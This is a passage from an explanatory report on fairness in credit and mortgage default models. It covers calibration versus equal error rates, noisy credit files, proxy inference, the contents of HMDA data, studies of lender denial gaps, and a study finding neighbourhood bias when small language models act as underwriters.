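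Inframarginality also means that a lender's decisions can violate predictive parity even when its scores are calibrated within groups. Predictive parity is the corresponding condition for decisions, and it requires approved applicants to default at the same rate in every group, and likewise for refused applicants. In the example with default rates of 2.4% and 3.6%, approval implies a different risk in each group, even though a score of 4% implies the same risk in both. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, show that applying one cut-off to a calibrated score generally violates predictive parity, even if the scores are each person's true risk.

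They tested this on historical credit-score data for White and Black Americans. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the same kind of data and describes a sample of 301,536 TransUnion scores from 2003. In that sample, default means falling at least 90 days behind on any account within 18 to 24 months, which is much more common than defaulting on a new loan.

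Benger and Ligett assigned each score a separate repayment rate for each race, so that the scores were calibrated within groups. They then predicted repayment for everyone whose chance of repaying was at least 50%.

| | White | Black | Both, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid, among those predicted to repay | 91% | 79% | 91% |
| Repaid, among those predicted to default | 20% | 13% | 23% |

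The adjusted rule is the most accurate one that satisfies predictive parity. It lowered the share of correct predictions only slightly, from 88.2% to 86.8%. But no simple cut-off could produce the required rates for White people, so the rule had to make some of their predictions partly at random. The figures also imply that it predicted repayment for fewer people in both groups. A lender that followed it would achieve parity by approving fewer applicants, with a stricter cut-off for Black applicants. The 50% cut-off is far looser than any mortgage lender's, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about mortgages.

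### The case for calibration

Lenders, auditors and courts may have to choose which of these conditions matters most, and a study's results can depend on that choice. Elzayn and colleagues applied six fairness measures to US mortgages.

The usual argument for calibration is that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. Otherwise, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a lender has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. For example, if a lender knew that a 5% score meant a 9% risk in one racial group and a 4% risk in another, it would be tempted to adjust for race.

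The philosopher Brian Hedden uses a thought experiment about coins to argue that fairness does not require equal error rates. Suppose each person holds a coin with a known bias, and an algorithm uses the bias to predict whether it will land heads. It is hard to see how this could be unfair to anyone. But if people in one room happen to hold more coins that favor heads, the algorithm's error rates will differ between rooms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the experiment comes from a reply, which contends that Hedden's argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. In lending, unlike in the coin example, risk has to be estimated from records that may be better for some groups than for others.

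Corbett-Davies and Goel give calibration a smaller role. They care more that a lender estimates each person's risk as well as it can and holds everyone to the same cut-off. Scores made this way will usually be calibrated, but the zip code example shows that a lender can also produce calibrated scores without making a serious effort to estimate each person's risk.

Others question whether fairness requires calibration. *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, a recent philosophical reply, starts from the fact that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose that half of group B's applicants with a score of 10% are women, who default 5% of the time, and half are men, who default 15% of the time. The score is calibrated for group B, but it overstates the women's risk and understates the men's. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that miscalibration between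 groups is unfair only in some settings. The book chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects the requirement entirely, arguing that people do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring.

### The case for equal error rates

Supporters of equal error rates argue first that borrowers who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan in either group. In the first example, that chance is 27% in group B and 77% in group A, and the borrowers in group B have done nothing to deserve the difference. Hardt and colleagues propose a standard they call equal opportunity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of would-be repayers in each group. A stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires the lender to approve the same share of would-be defaulters in each group.

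Hardt and colleagues argue mainly that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. Under a single cut-off, the burden of inaccurate predictions falls on the applicants whose risk the model predicts poorly, and they can do nothing about it. Equal opportunity shifts that burden to the lender, which can respond by collecting better data. In the 2003 credit data, scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for White people. Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender using one cut-off for everyone would earn 99.3% of the maximum possible profit. It would earn 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% if it had to approve the same share of every group.

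The cost can be much higher when the score is crude. To match group A's 77% in the first example, the lender would have to approve about 510 of the 750 people in group B with a 10% risk, while still refusing everyone in group A with that risk. At an expected loss of $4,000 each, these loans would reduce the lender's $4 million profit by about half. About 51 of the borrowers would default. With the ten-to-one ratio of harm to benefit used earlier, the loans would also hurt the borrowers on average.

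Unequal error rates are also an unreliable sign that predictions are less informative for one group. In the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that predictions ranked Black defendants by risk slightly better than White defendants (AUCs of 0.76 and 0.75), even though the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalize the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. A lender could likewise pass an error-rate test by discarding information about one group of applicants.

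When a mortgage model's error rates differ between groups, it is better for the lender to look for missing information than to close the gap by changing cut-offs. If the lender finds useful data, such as a record of paying rent, it can approve more good borrowers without accepting more risk.

An auditor has to examine what goes into a model as well as its scores and outcomes. Hardt and colleagues showed why with two hypothetical situations. In one, the most accurate score depends partly on group membership or on a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it depends only on something like income, which directly affects repayment and differs between the groups. The two situations seem very different morally, but they produce exactly the same statistical pattern of scores, groups and outcomes, so no test of calibration or error rates could tell them apart.

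## Why a model that never sees race or sex can be miscalibrated by group

A model that never sees race or sex gives the same prediction to any two applicants with identical files. If two groups default at different rates even when their files match, that prediction will be wrong for at least one group.

Suppose that among applicants with identical files, 4% of those in group A and 7% of those in group B would default. If a third of these applicants belong to group B, the most accurate prediction a model can make without knowing an applicant's group is 5%, which overstates group A's risk by one percentage point and understates group B's by two. More training data would not help, because 5% is already the correct average. The errors disappear only if the two groups' default rates for that file are equal, or if the file reveals which group an applicant belongs to. Otherwise, the score is miscalibrated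 by group unless the errors cancel out among the different files that receive the same score.

### Factors missing from the file

The gap between 4% and 7% could come from family money. Suppose one in ten of these applicants in each group will lose a job. In group A, relatives can cover the mortgage in six out of ten of those cases, so 4% of applicants default. In group B, relatives can do so in only three out of ten, so 7% default. An ordinary credit file doesn't include parents' savings or help from relatives, so the model overstates risk for group A and understates it for group B.

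A model can also overstate a group's risk when it leaves out a relevant factor. Coots and colleagues tested a blind model of personal loans and found that it overstated women's risk. This would happen if the model's inputs left out something that made women more likely to repay than men with similar files.

Income and wealth are the most obvious factors a model might be missing, but they explain only part of the gap in delinquency between Black and White adults. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black adults had recently been 90 or more days late on a debt or bill, compared with 36% of White adults. Black adults in their twenties ranked about 16 percentiles lower in income than White adults, and each higher income percentile was associated with a delinquency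 rate 0.35 percentage points lower. Income could therefore account for about 5.5 points of the 37-point gap, or 15%. Adding detailed income histories raised the share to at most 19%, and adding wealth raised it to at most 33%. Similar gaps remained even among people who consistently earned more than $300,000 a year.

A parent's credit score accounted for about a third of the gap, even after Bakker and colleagues adjusted for both generations' income and wealth. Where someone grew up also mattered. The researchers found some evidence that money from relatives and friends helps people repay, but concluded that it was unlikely to fully explain the differences. A lender that added income and savings to a credit score would probably still miss much of what separates the groups.

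These results concern the whole gap in delinquency, not the part that remains among people with the same score. They also cover all kinds of debts and bills. Bakker and colleagues note that a sudden loss of income may still be an important trigger of mortgage defaults.

### Flawed default labels

A model's training labels record who defaulted. If those labels are wrong for one group, the model's predictions will be wrong in the same way.

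Common credit scores predict whether a person will fall 90 days behind on any debt, but a mortgage lender wants to know whether the person will fall behind on the mortgage. Bakker and colleagues found that the most common source of serious delinquency among young adults in their data was unpaid phone, television, electricity and gas bills that had gone to collections. Medical bills came next, and mortgages, car loans and credit cards were much less common sources.

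Suppose two people each leave a $90 phone bill unpaid. One phone company writes off the debt, and the other hands it to a collector who reports it to a credit bureau. Only the second customer counts as having defaulted. If collectors pursue one group's small bills more often, the label overstates that group's mortgage risk. The label understates a group's risk if the group borrows from lenders who don't report missed payments, because some of its defaults are never recorded.

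Blattner and Nelson found that mortgage default and default on other debts overlap only partly. Among about 19 million people who had obtained mortgages, 42% of those who fell 90 days behind on other debts also fell behind on the mortgage. Of those who fell behind on the mortgage, 35% also fell 90 days behind on another debt.

The terms of past loans can also distort the label. A 30-year loan of $200,000 costs about $1,199 a month at 6% interest and $1,331 at 7%. If lenders used to charge one group the higher rate for the same risk, some of its members will have defaulted because of the extra $132 a month. A blind model would associate those defaults with features that were common in that group's files. Once lenders charged everyone the same rate, the model would overstate the group's risk.

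An auditor who checks predictions against the same kind of label used to train the model may find nothing wrong, because a score can be calibrated to reported phone bills and still misstate the risk on a mortgage.

### A changed economy

A lender needs two years of payments to know who defaulted within two years, so even a new model reflects an older economy. Statisticians call the resulting loss of accuracy drift. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 3% risk for two groups of borrowers, and then a recession raises the true risk to 4% in one group and 6% in the other. The model now understates risk by one percentage point for the first group and three for the second. If the lender retrained the model on recession data, it would overstate risk in the recovery, again by more for the second group.

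Blattner and Nelson cite research finding that the earnings of minority and low-income workers rise and fall more with the business cycle. That would make them the second group in this example. But mortgage delinquencies also rose markedly among people with high credit scores during the 2007–2009 crisis, so the groups that a downturn hits hardest can vary.

Frequent retraining can limit drift. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores: Performance and Equity*, built a default model from Experian credit records for 2004 to 2015 and retrained it for every quarter on data from two years earlier. Its AUC stayed at about 0.91 through the crisis, while a widely used credit score's AUC averaged 0.85 and dropped notably. But AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers, so the model's predicted risks could still have become less accurate.

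### Sparse files and noisy scores

A credit file with two accounts gives a lender less information than one with twelve. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts.

Sparse files make a score noisy, meaning that it gives safe and risky applicants the same value. A noisy score can still be calibrated. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 applicants, each with a true risk of either 2% or 10%. An applicant's file gives either a good signal, indicating 2%, or a bad signal, indicating 10%. Full files give the correct signal more often than sparse ones.

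| | Full files | Sparse files | Sparse files, riskier group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at 2% / at 10% | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 250 / 750 |
| Signals that are correct | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Default rate after a good signal | 2.8% | 4.4% | 6.5% |
| Default rate after a bad signal | 9.2% | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Safe applicants with a bad signal | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 250 (30%) |

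If the lender scored each group using that group's own default rates from the table, all the scores would be calibrated. Noise would still hurt applicants with sparse files, because it would make 30% of the safe ones look risky, compared with 10% of safe applicants with full files.

Suppose a model uses only the signal and pools the first two groups. It predicts a default rate of 3.6% after a good signal and 8.4% after a bad one. Its average prediction for each group is 6%, which matches the group's actual default rate. But for applicants with sparse files, it understates the risk after a good signal (3.6% against 4.4%) and overstates it after a bad one (8.4% against 7.6%). For applicants with full files, it overstates the risk after a good signal and understates it after a bad one.

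A model could fix this by accounting for file length, but that would not help with the last two groups, whose files are equally sparse. When a signal is weak, an applicant's risk depends heavily on the group's average risk, which a blind model doesn't take into account. Pooling these two groups gives default rates of 5.3% after a good signal and 8.4% after a bad one. Both figures understate the riskier group's risk and overstate the other's. Better files would narrow the difference between the groups. If signals were correct 90% of the time in both, the groups' default rates after a good signal would be 2.8% and 4.0%, a gap of 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.1.

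Using simulated scores, Blattner and Nelson also found that noise alone made default rates differ between groups at the same score, provided that the groups' true risks were distributed differently. In their real data, default rates fell less steeply with rising scores for minority applicants than for others, as we would expect if minority applicants' scores were noisier. Bakker and colleagues found that credit scores understated the differences in delinquency between groups most for people in their early to mid-twenties, whose files are short. The error shrank as files grew but never disappeared.

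### How much noisier the scores are

Blattner and Nelson's 2021 study, *How Costly is Noise?*, remains the most detailed attempt to measure this noise among mortgage applicants. They linked 2009–2017 TransUnion credit records for 50 million people to property records and a marketing database. They used BISG to estimate each person's race or ethnicity from name and address. They tested VantageScore 3.0, the predecessor of the version Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac now accept.

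The study included people whom lenders had refused, to get around selective labels. It counted an application as refused if a mortgage lender had checked someone's credit and no new mortgage appeared within three quarters. It then tracked whether the person fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line over the next two years. The weak link between mortgage default and other defaults suggests that this is a rough substitute for observing mortgage default.

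The score's AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% below the 0.863 for others. For the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes, it was 0.787, 9% below the 0.868 for everyone else.

They then found that the contents of applicants' files accounted for about half of the shortfall. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few accounts, a past default or only one type of credit, all of which make future default harder to predict. The researchers also tested whether a single formula, fitted mostly to the majority, suited other applicants badly. They trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, but using a separate model for each group barely changed the shortfall, and neither did giving the groups equal weight.

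The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no past default, and adding payday-loan records did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspected that less stable incomes made these applicants' first default inherently harder to predict, though they could not rule out that other data, such as bank-account records, would help.

To estimate the effect on approvals, they built a model of mortgage lending, fitted mainly to refinancing. They estimated the risk of borrowers near the approval cut-off from the extra loans banks make just before government examiners review their lending in poorer areas. The model predicted that if minority applicants' scores were as precise as other applicants' scores, their approval rate would rise from 37.4% to 45.4%, and the gap with other applicants would fall from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points.

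Precise scores would barely narrow the approval gap for low-income applicants, from 17.8 to 17.0 points, partly because lenders would also identify risky applicants they now approve by mistake. The widely quoted estimate that precise scores would halve the gap therefore holds only for minority applicants. The estimate also comes from a model that leaves out interest rates and assumes perfect competition between lenders.

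Bakker and colleagues cite a 2024 version of the paper as finding no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. That could be consistent with the flatter slope in the 2021 version, since errors in opposite directions at the two ends of the scale can average to nearly zero.

### Whether better modeling can help

Blattner and Nelson concluded that more advanced prediction technology cannot fix this, because the problem is in the data. Albanesi and Vamossy concluded the opposite. Their model uses only information that credit scores may legally use, and it combines a neural network with boosted decision trees, which are built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They found that it improved accuracy most for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and attributed this to its better handling of thin credit files and past defaults. It also ranked these borrowers more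 favorably in most cases, especially those who went on to repay. One reason may be that it gave less weight than conventional scores to length of credit history and recent credit applications.

The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. Blattner and Nelson also tried boosted trees, and their AUC figures show the same pattern that Albanesi and Vamossy describe.

| Applicants | Commercial score | Boosted trees | Gain |
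|---|---|---|---|
| Non-minority | 0.829 | 0.887 | 0.058 |
| Minority | 0.774 | 0.840 | 0.066 |
| Higher-income | 0.830 | 0.891 | 0.061 |
| Low-income | 0.744 | 0.814 | 0.070 |

(The commercial score's figures are lower here than above because they come from the smaller sample.) Better modeling made predictions more accurate for everyone, and slightly more so for minority and low-income applicants. With boosted trees, predictions for minority applicants were a little more accurate than the commercial score's predictions for everyone else, but the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants fell only from 0.055 to 0.047. A lender that wants to refuse fewer creditworthy minority applicants has good reason to use the better model, but most of the gap will remain.

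The studies also cover different people. Albanesi and Vamossy sampled from everyone with a credit report, including many who would never apply for a mortgage and whose files may be thinner, so there was more room to improve predictions. Their data included zip codes but not individuals' race.

Neither study shows whether a better model would be calibrated within groups. Albanesi and Vamossy compared rankings, and a group can move up the ranking without its predicted default rates becoming accurate. If existing scores already understate a group's risk, as Bakker and colleagues found for Black borrowers, moving everyone in that group up would make the error worse, though moving up only those who will repay would not. Bakker and colleagues also built their own predictions of delinquency and found patterns broadly similar to those in VantageScore 4.0. They concluded in 2026 that the problem lies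 in the information on credit reports rather than in any one scoring method, which supports Blattner and Nelson's view.

### How a flexible model infers a missing trait

A model that isn't given race may still pick up part of race's effect from other variables, which economists call triangulation. In a talk, Walther (2020) illustrated this with red and blue borrowers and a characteristic, *x*, that has no linear correlation with color. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which *x* has no effect on default and the risk of default is 3% for red borrowers and 6% for blue borrowers.

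| Value of *x* | Red borrowers | Blue borrowers | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 150 | 5.25% |
| Middle | 500 | 100 | 3.5% |
| High | 50 | 150 | 5.25% |

A model that can only fit a straight line finds no trend and predicts 4.2% for everyone. A more flexible model predicts 3.5% in the middle and 5.25% at both ends, because blue borrowers are concentrated at the ends. The average prediction for blue borrowers rises from 4.2% to 4.8%, and the average for red borrowers falls to 3.8%. Each average is now closer to the group's true rate, so triangulation has made the model better calibrated for each color. But the 100 red borrowers at the ends are worse off, because the model now predicts a 5.25% risk for them when their true risk is 3%. It does so only because most people who resemble them are blue.

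Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther (2022) tested this on US mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?*, comparing traditional default models with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used 9.4 million loans from 2009 to 2013 and defined default as being 90 or more days late within three years (Ramadorai 2023, presentation). According to an interview about the research, the Stone Centre's *Predictably unequal?*, the random forest predicted a lower risk than the traditional models for about 65% of White and Asian borrowers but only about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

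That difference could have arisen because the random forest was inferring race from the permitted variables, or because it found real, complicated relationships between those variables and default that happened to favor some groups. According to an article on VoxEU, the researchers separated the two explanations by first adding race to a traditional model and measuring how much its predictions improved. They then kept race in and switched to the random forest, so any further improvement had to come from the forest's flexibility. Most of the total improvement came from this second step.

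For borrowers whose predicted risk rose, the higher figure may be more accurate if the traditional model had understated their risk. The result also depends on which models and populations are compared. Fuster and colleagues compared two mortgage-default models among people who already had mortgages. Two years later, Albanesi and Vamossy compared machine learning with a conventional credit score across the whole population and found that machine learning improved the standing of most disadvantaged groups.

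How well a model can infer an applicant's group from other variables depends on the data. Blattner and Nelson used boosted trees to predict minority status from credit reports alone, with an AUC of 0.73, and correctly identified only 15% of minority applicants. Low income was much easier to predict, with an AUC of 0.85.

The terms of a loan can also act as a proxy for a trait the model doesn't see. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) trained models on 1.3 million personal loans from LendingClub, an online lender. With income included, the model flagged 73% of low-income defaulters but only 56% of high-income ones, a gap of 17 points, even though its calibration curves for the income groups were nearly identical. Removing income cut the gap to 7.5 points. Removing the interest rate as well cut it to about 3 points, because the lender had given high earners lower rates and the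 model had learned to associate low rates with low risk. Boddupalli attributes most of the remaining gap to loan size and home ownership, which also vary with income. Some of the gap might exist even without these proxies, since a model with a single cut-off will usually flag a smaller share of defaulters in a lower-risk group.

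## What HMDA data record and what they leave out

HMDA data are the main public source on who gets a mortgage in the United States. Lenders report each applicant's race, sex and income and whether the application was approved, but nothing about what happened to the loan afterward. On their own, the data therefore cannot show whether a default model is calibrated for any group. Credit bureaus record who fell behind on a debt, but not anyone's race.

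### What a record contains

Regulators hold a confidential version of the data. The public version leaves out or blurs some details to protect applicants' privacy.

| Subject | Public version | Confidential version only |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Race, ethnicity, sex, income, age range | Exact age, credit score |
| Loan | Type, purpose, interest rate, fees, loan-to-value ratio, amount to the nearest $10,000 band | Exact amount |
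| Debt-to-income ratio | Exact from 36% to 49%, otherwise a range | Exact at every level |
| Property | Census tract, value to the nearest $10,000 band | Street address, exact value |
| Decision | Outcome, year, reasons for denial, name of any automated underwriting system | Exact dates, the system's recommendation |
| Repayment | Nothing | Nothing |

Many of these fields are recent. Lenders have had to report the credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio behind their decisions only since 2018, as Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024) explain in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*. That year, applicants also became able to name a more specific racial or ethnic group, such as Korean or Puerto Rican. Lenders that made fewer than 500 ordinary mortgages in each of the two previous years, and that meet certain other conditions, may leave some of the newer fields blank.

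Lenders also report which scoring model produced the credit score. Analysts will need that field for 2026 applications, because a Classic FICO score of 700 and a VantageScore of 700 can indicate different levels of risk.

Even the confidential version of the HMDA data omits much of what an underwriter sees, including savings, length of employment and the details of past debts. It also records applications rather than people, so someone whom one lender refuses and another approves appears twice, with nothing to link the two records.

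Race is often missing too. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev found that 9.6% of applications for standard home-purchase loans in 2018 and 2019 listed no race or ethnicity for any applicant. Lenders denied these applications 3.2 percentage points more often than those of non-Hispanic White applicants, so an auditor who drops the applications with missing data may distort the comparison between groups.

### Who must report in 2026

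The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the HMDA rules, exempts the smallest lenders from collecting data. Its *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C) Adjustment to Asset-Size Exemption Threshold* (2026) exempts banks, savings associations and credit unions for 2026 if they had assets of $59 million or less at the end of 2025. Larger lenders are covered only if, in each of the two previous years, they made at least 25 ordinary mortgages or opened at least 200 home-secured credit lines. Lenders that operate only outside metropolitan areas are also exempt.

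Lewis-Faupel and Tenev cite a CFPB analysis suggesting that only about half of mortgage lenders report HMDA data, but that those that do make around 90% of loans. The 2025 data cover 4,782 institutions, according to the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC, 2026), which publishes them.

These rules may change. On March 13, 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order No. 14393. Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit*, which directs the CFPB to consider exempting more small banks and excluding inquiries from reporting. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order aims to reduce lenders' compliance burden and protect borrowers' privacy. The order did not itself change the rules, which remained fully in effect at the end of March, as Financial Services Perspectives (2026) advised lenders.

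Raising the asset threshold could also lead to a lawsuit. Congress wrote the threshold into the statute, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026) questions whether the CFPB can change it by regulation. According to Cooley's *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights*, the CFPB asked for public comment under the same order in July 2026, but on the paperwork borrowers receive and their right to cancel certain loans.

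A higher reporting threshold would affect auditors most in places where small banks do much of the lending. Stronger privacy protection could affect them more widely, because researchers find a borrower's repayment record using the same details that could identify the borrower.

### What an approval model learns from past decisions

A model trained on HMDA data alone can only be an approval model. It avoids the selective labels problem because every completed application has a decision, but it is trained to predict that decision even if the lender was wrong.

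Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply with identical files and the same true risk, and lenders approve 90% of group A and 80% of group B. An approval model that predicts 90% for A and 80% for B is perfectly calibrated within groups, but a lender that followed it would continue the bias. A model that could not distinguish the groups would predict 85% for everyone, which is miscalibrated for both groups but fairer. Calibration within groups is a poor goal for an approval model because it measures how closely the model's predictions match past decisions, including the biased ones.

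Withholding race or ethnicity does not reliably prevent this. Tenev (2024), in *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, tested this by adding a known bias to real HMDA data. He started with about 2.07 million applications from 2018 for conventional 30-year home-purchase loans. Lenders had denied 9.5% of Hispanic or Latino applicants and 6.2% of everyone else. Tenev then changed randomly chosen approvals of Hispanic applicants to denials until their denial rate doubled.

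Tenev next trained boosted trees on the altered decisions. The model could use credit score, income, the two ratios, and the property's type, value, state and county, but not ethnicity. He also tried three methods of removing the bias. Each uses ethnicity during training, but none gives different predictions to applicants who differ only in ethnicity. He set the cut-offs so that every model denied about 7.2% of all applicants, matching the denial rate in the altered data.

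| | Hispanic or Latino applicants denied | Other applicants denied |
|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Decisions with added bias | 19.3% | 6.2% |
| Blind model | 17.3% | 6.4% |
| Average of the predictions for each ethnicity | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| More favorable of the two predictions | 13.6% | 6.7% |
| Penalty for predictions associated with ethnicity | 10.9% | 6.9% |

The blind model reproduced most of the added bias, because the permitted variables contained enough information to guess who was Hispanic. It denied far too many Hispanic applicants, but its AUC barely reflected this because it still ranked them well against one another. When Tenev compared that ranking with lenders' original decisions, the AUC was 0.765, almost the same as the 0.770 for the averaging method.

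The penalty brought the denial rates closest together but substantially reduced accuracy. Its AUC against the original decisions for all applicants was 0.704, compared with 0.785 for the averaging method, and it missed more of the applications that lenders had denied.

Tenev then simulated a different bias, changing approvals to denials in the neighborhoods with the largest Hispanic shares. The blind model reproduced this bias too, although its only location data was the county. Choosing the more favorable prediction failed to reverse about two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants, because the bias affected applicants of every ethnicity in those neighborhoods. Averaging over both ethnicity and county worked much better, but a lender would have to suspect a location bias to try it.

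Because Tenev created the bias, he knew which denials were wrong, information that an auditor with real HMDA data lacks. The experiment shows that an approval model can learn bias even when ethnicity is not an input, but it does not measure how much bias the original decisions contained.

### Language models as underwriters

A language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, can act as an approval model. It learns from large amounts of text rather than from a lender's files, so any bias may have a source other than past decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models on real HMDA applications.

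One study took applications that lenders had denied in 2023 in five states, from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. It matched each application with a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. It then gave each model two versions of the application that differed only in the neighborhood's relative income and minority share. The applicant's income, loan and ratios stayed the same. This produced 8,373 pairs.

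Three of the four models denied the minority-neighborhood version significantly more often. The average gap was 12 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a finance-adapted version of that model, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications in New York's Hispanic neighborhoods and 34.0% of the same applications when they were moved to a White neighborhood.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had an average gap of only 0.6 points, but its stated reasons for denial differed by neighborhood. The models chose from the nine reasons that HMDA uses, which include debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral and "other", which gives an applicant little to act on. When Mistral-7B denied both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighborhood in New York, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the White-neighborhood versions. The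 finance model cited credit history more often in minority neighborhoods, although the prompt contained no credit information.

Telling the models to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighborhood demographics cut its gap from 12 points to 5.6, but asking it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a general instruction to be unbiased and obey ECOA raised the gap from 4.1 points to 6.8.

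These results are a reason for caution about one way of using language models, but they are little evidence about the systems that lenders use. The prompt stated the neighborhood's minority share, which a lender has no good reason to give an underwriting model. It also left out the credit score and savings, so the models had little other information to use. All four models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and Agarwal and colleagues used a prompt format that did not match the one each model was trained on. The study also could not test whether the models approved the right people, because lenders had denied every application and nobody knows who would have repaid.

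The study shows why an auditor should compare denial reasons as well as denial rates. But even an accurate reason leaves out how far the applicant was from approval. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) used a model trained on mortgage data to estimate that distance as the smallest changes in a refused applicant's finances that would reverse the decision. Refused women needed larger changes than refused men, even when the model met standard tests of equal treatment.

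### Denial gaps among similar applicants

HMDA data are better suited to measuring how lenders treat applicants with similar applications. In 2023, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. But Black applicants have lower credit scores and smaller down payments on average, so the raw gap in denial rates mixes differences in treatment with differences in the applications.

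Lewis-Faupel and Tenev, economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, tried to separate the two. They used 4.1 million applications for standard home-purchase loans from 2018 and 2019, including the confidential credit scores. They compared applicants in the same narrow bands of credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, then added a control for the lender. The table shows how many percentage points more often lenders denied each group than non-Hispanic White applicants, whose denial rate was 5.3%.

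| Applicants | No controls | Similar score and ratios | Also controlling for lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Asian | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 5.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The three financial measures account for more than half of the gap for Black and Hispanic applicants, but much less for Asian applicants. Black borrowers paid interest rates 0.18 percentage points higher than White borrowers before any controls, but only 0.01 points higher after all controls.

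Other researchers find denial gaps of a similar size. In a 2022 version of *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (final version published in 2025), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo studied applications that went through automated underwriting systems. They also controlled for the systems' recommendations, which reflect credit-report and savings details that HMDA data lack. According to Lewis-Faupel and Tenev's summary of that version, lenders still denied applicants from some minority groups one to two percentage points more often than similar White applicants. Bhutta and colleagues argued that factors missing from the data, such as incomplete applications, might explain the difference.

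Economists have argued over such missing factors for decades. In 1996, Munnell and colleagues added financial details from Boston lenders to HMDA data and found that a racial gap in denials shrank but remained. In 1998, Harrison claimed that including other variables eliminated the gap.

Lewis-Faupel and Tenev calculated how strong a missing factor would have to be to eliminate the denial gap. For Hispanic applicants, a factor would be enough if it explained 2.29% of the variation in denials that the controls leave unexplained and 2.29% of the remaining variation in who is Hispanic. Credit score explains 4.52% of the first and 0.74% of the second. They found that a missing factor as strong as credit score in both respects would not eliminate the gap for any group, but one twice as strong would eliminate it for Black and Hispanic applicants.

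No single missing factor is likely to be that strong, but several together might be. Savings are an obvious candidate, because lenders consider them and Black and White families with the same income often have very different wealth. The remaining gap of two or three points is therefore best read as Lewis-Faupel and Tenev describe it, as a rough upper limit on unequal treatment by lenders across the whole market, though an individual lender could be much worse.

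The data also exclude people whom a loan officer discouraged from applying. Controlling for lender removes any gap that arises because minority applicants tend to go to stricter lenders.

Miscalibrated credit scores can also mislead these studies, which treat applicants with the same score as equally risky on that measure. If the score understates one group's risk, a lender with additional information may deny more of that group without treating anyone unfairly, and the study will report an unexplained gap. If the score overstates a group's risk, lenders that rely on it will deny too many applicants from that group, but the study will find no gap because everyone with the same score has the same chance of approval. Coots and colleagues found that women's risk was overstated in this way in personal lending. A study of denials can't detect this error without repayment records.

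### Joining applications to repayment records

To test a default model by race, researchers join HMDA data to a second source that records payments. The two sources share no identifier, so researchers have to match each loan on its characteristics.

Suppose a servicer, a company that collects mortgage payments, has a record of a $243,000 home purchase loan that closed on May 14, 2019. A researcher with the confidential HMDA data can look for a $243,000 purchase loan that closed at about that time in a census tract overlapping the same zip code. If only one loan fits, the researcher accepts the match and adds the borrower's race to the payment record. If three fit, researchers usually discard them. The public data list the same loan at $245,000, the midpoint of its band, and give only the year it closed. Many more loans will fit, although the interest rate, public since 2018, helps tell them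 apart.

Another possible source is Freddie Mac's public loan data, which include credit scores and monthly payments but not race, and give only the first three digits of the zip code. HMDA data record which loans Freddie Mac bought, but only if the sale took place in the year the loan was made, so a loan made in December and sold in January isn't marked as a Freddie Mac purchase. The Freddie Mac data also leave out FHA loans and loans that banks keep, so a score calibrated in these data may not be calibrated for the whole market.

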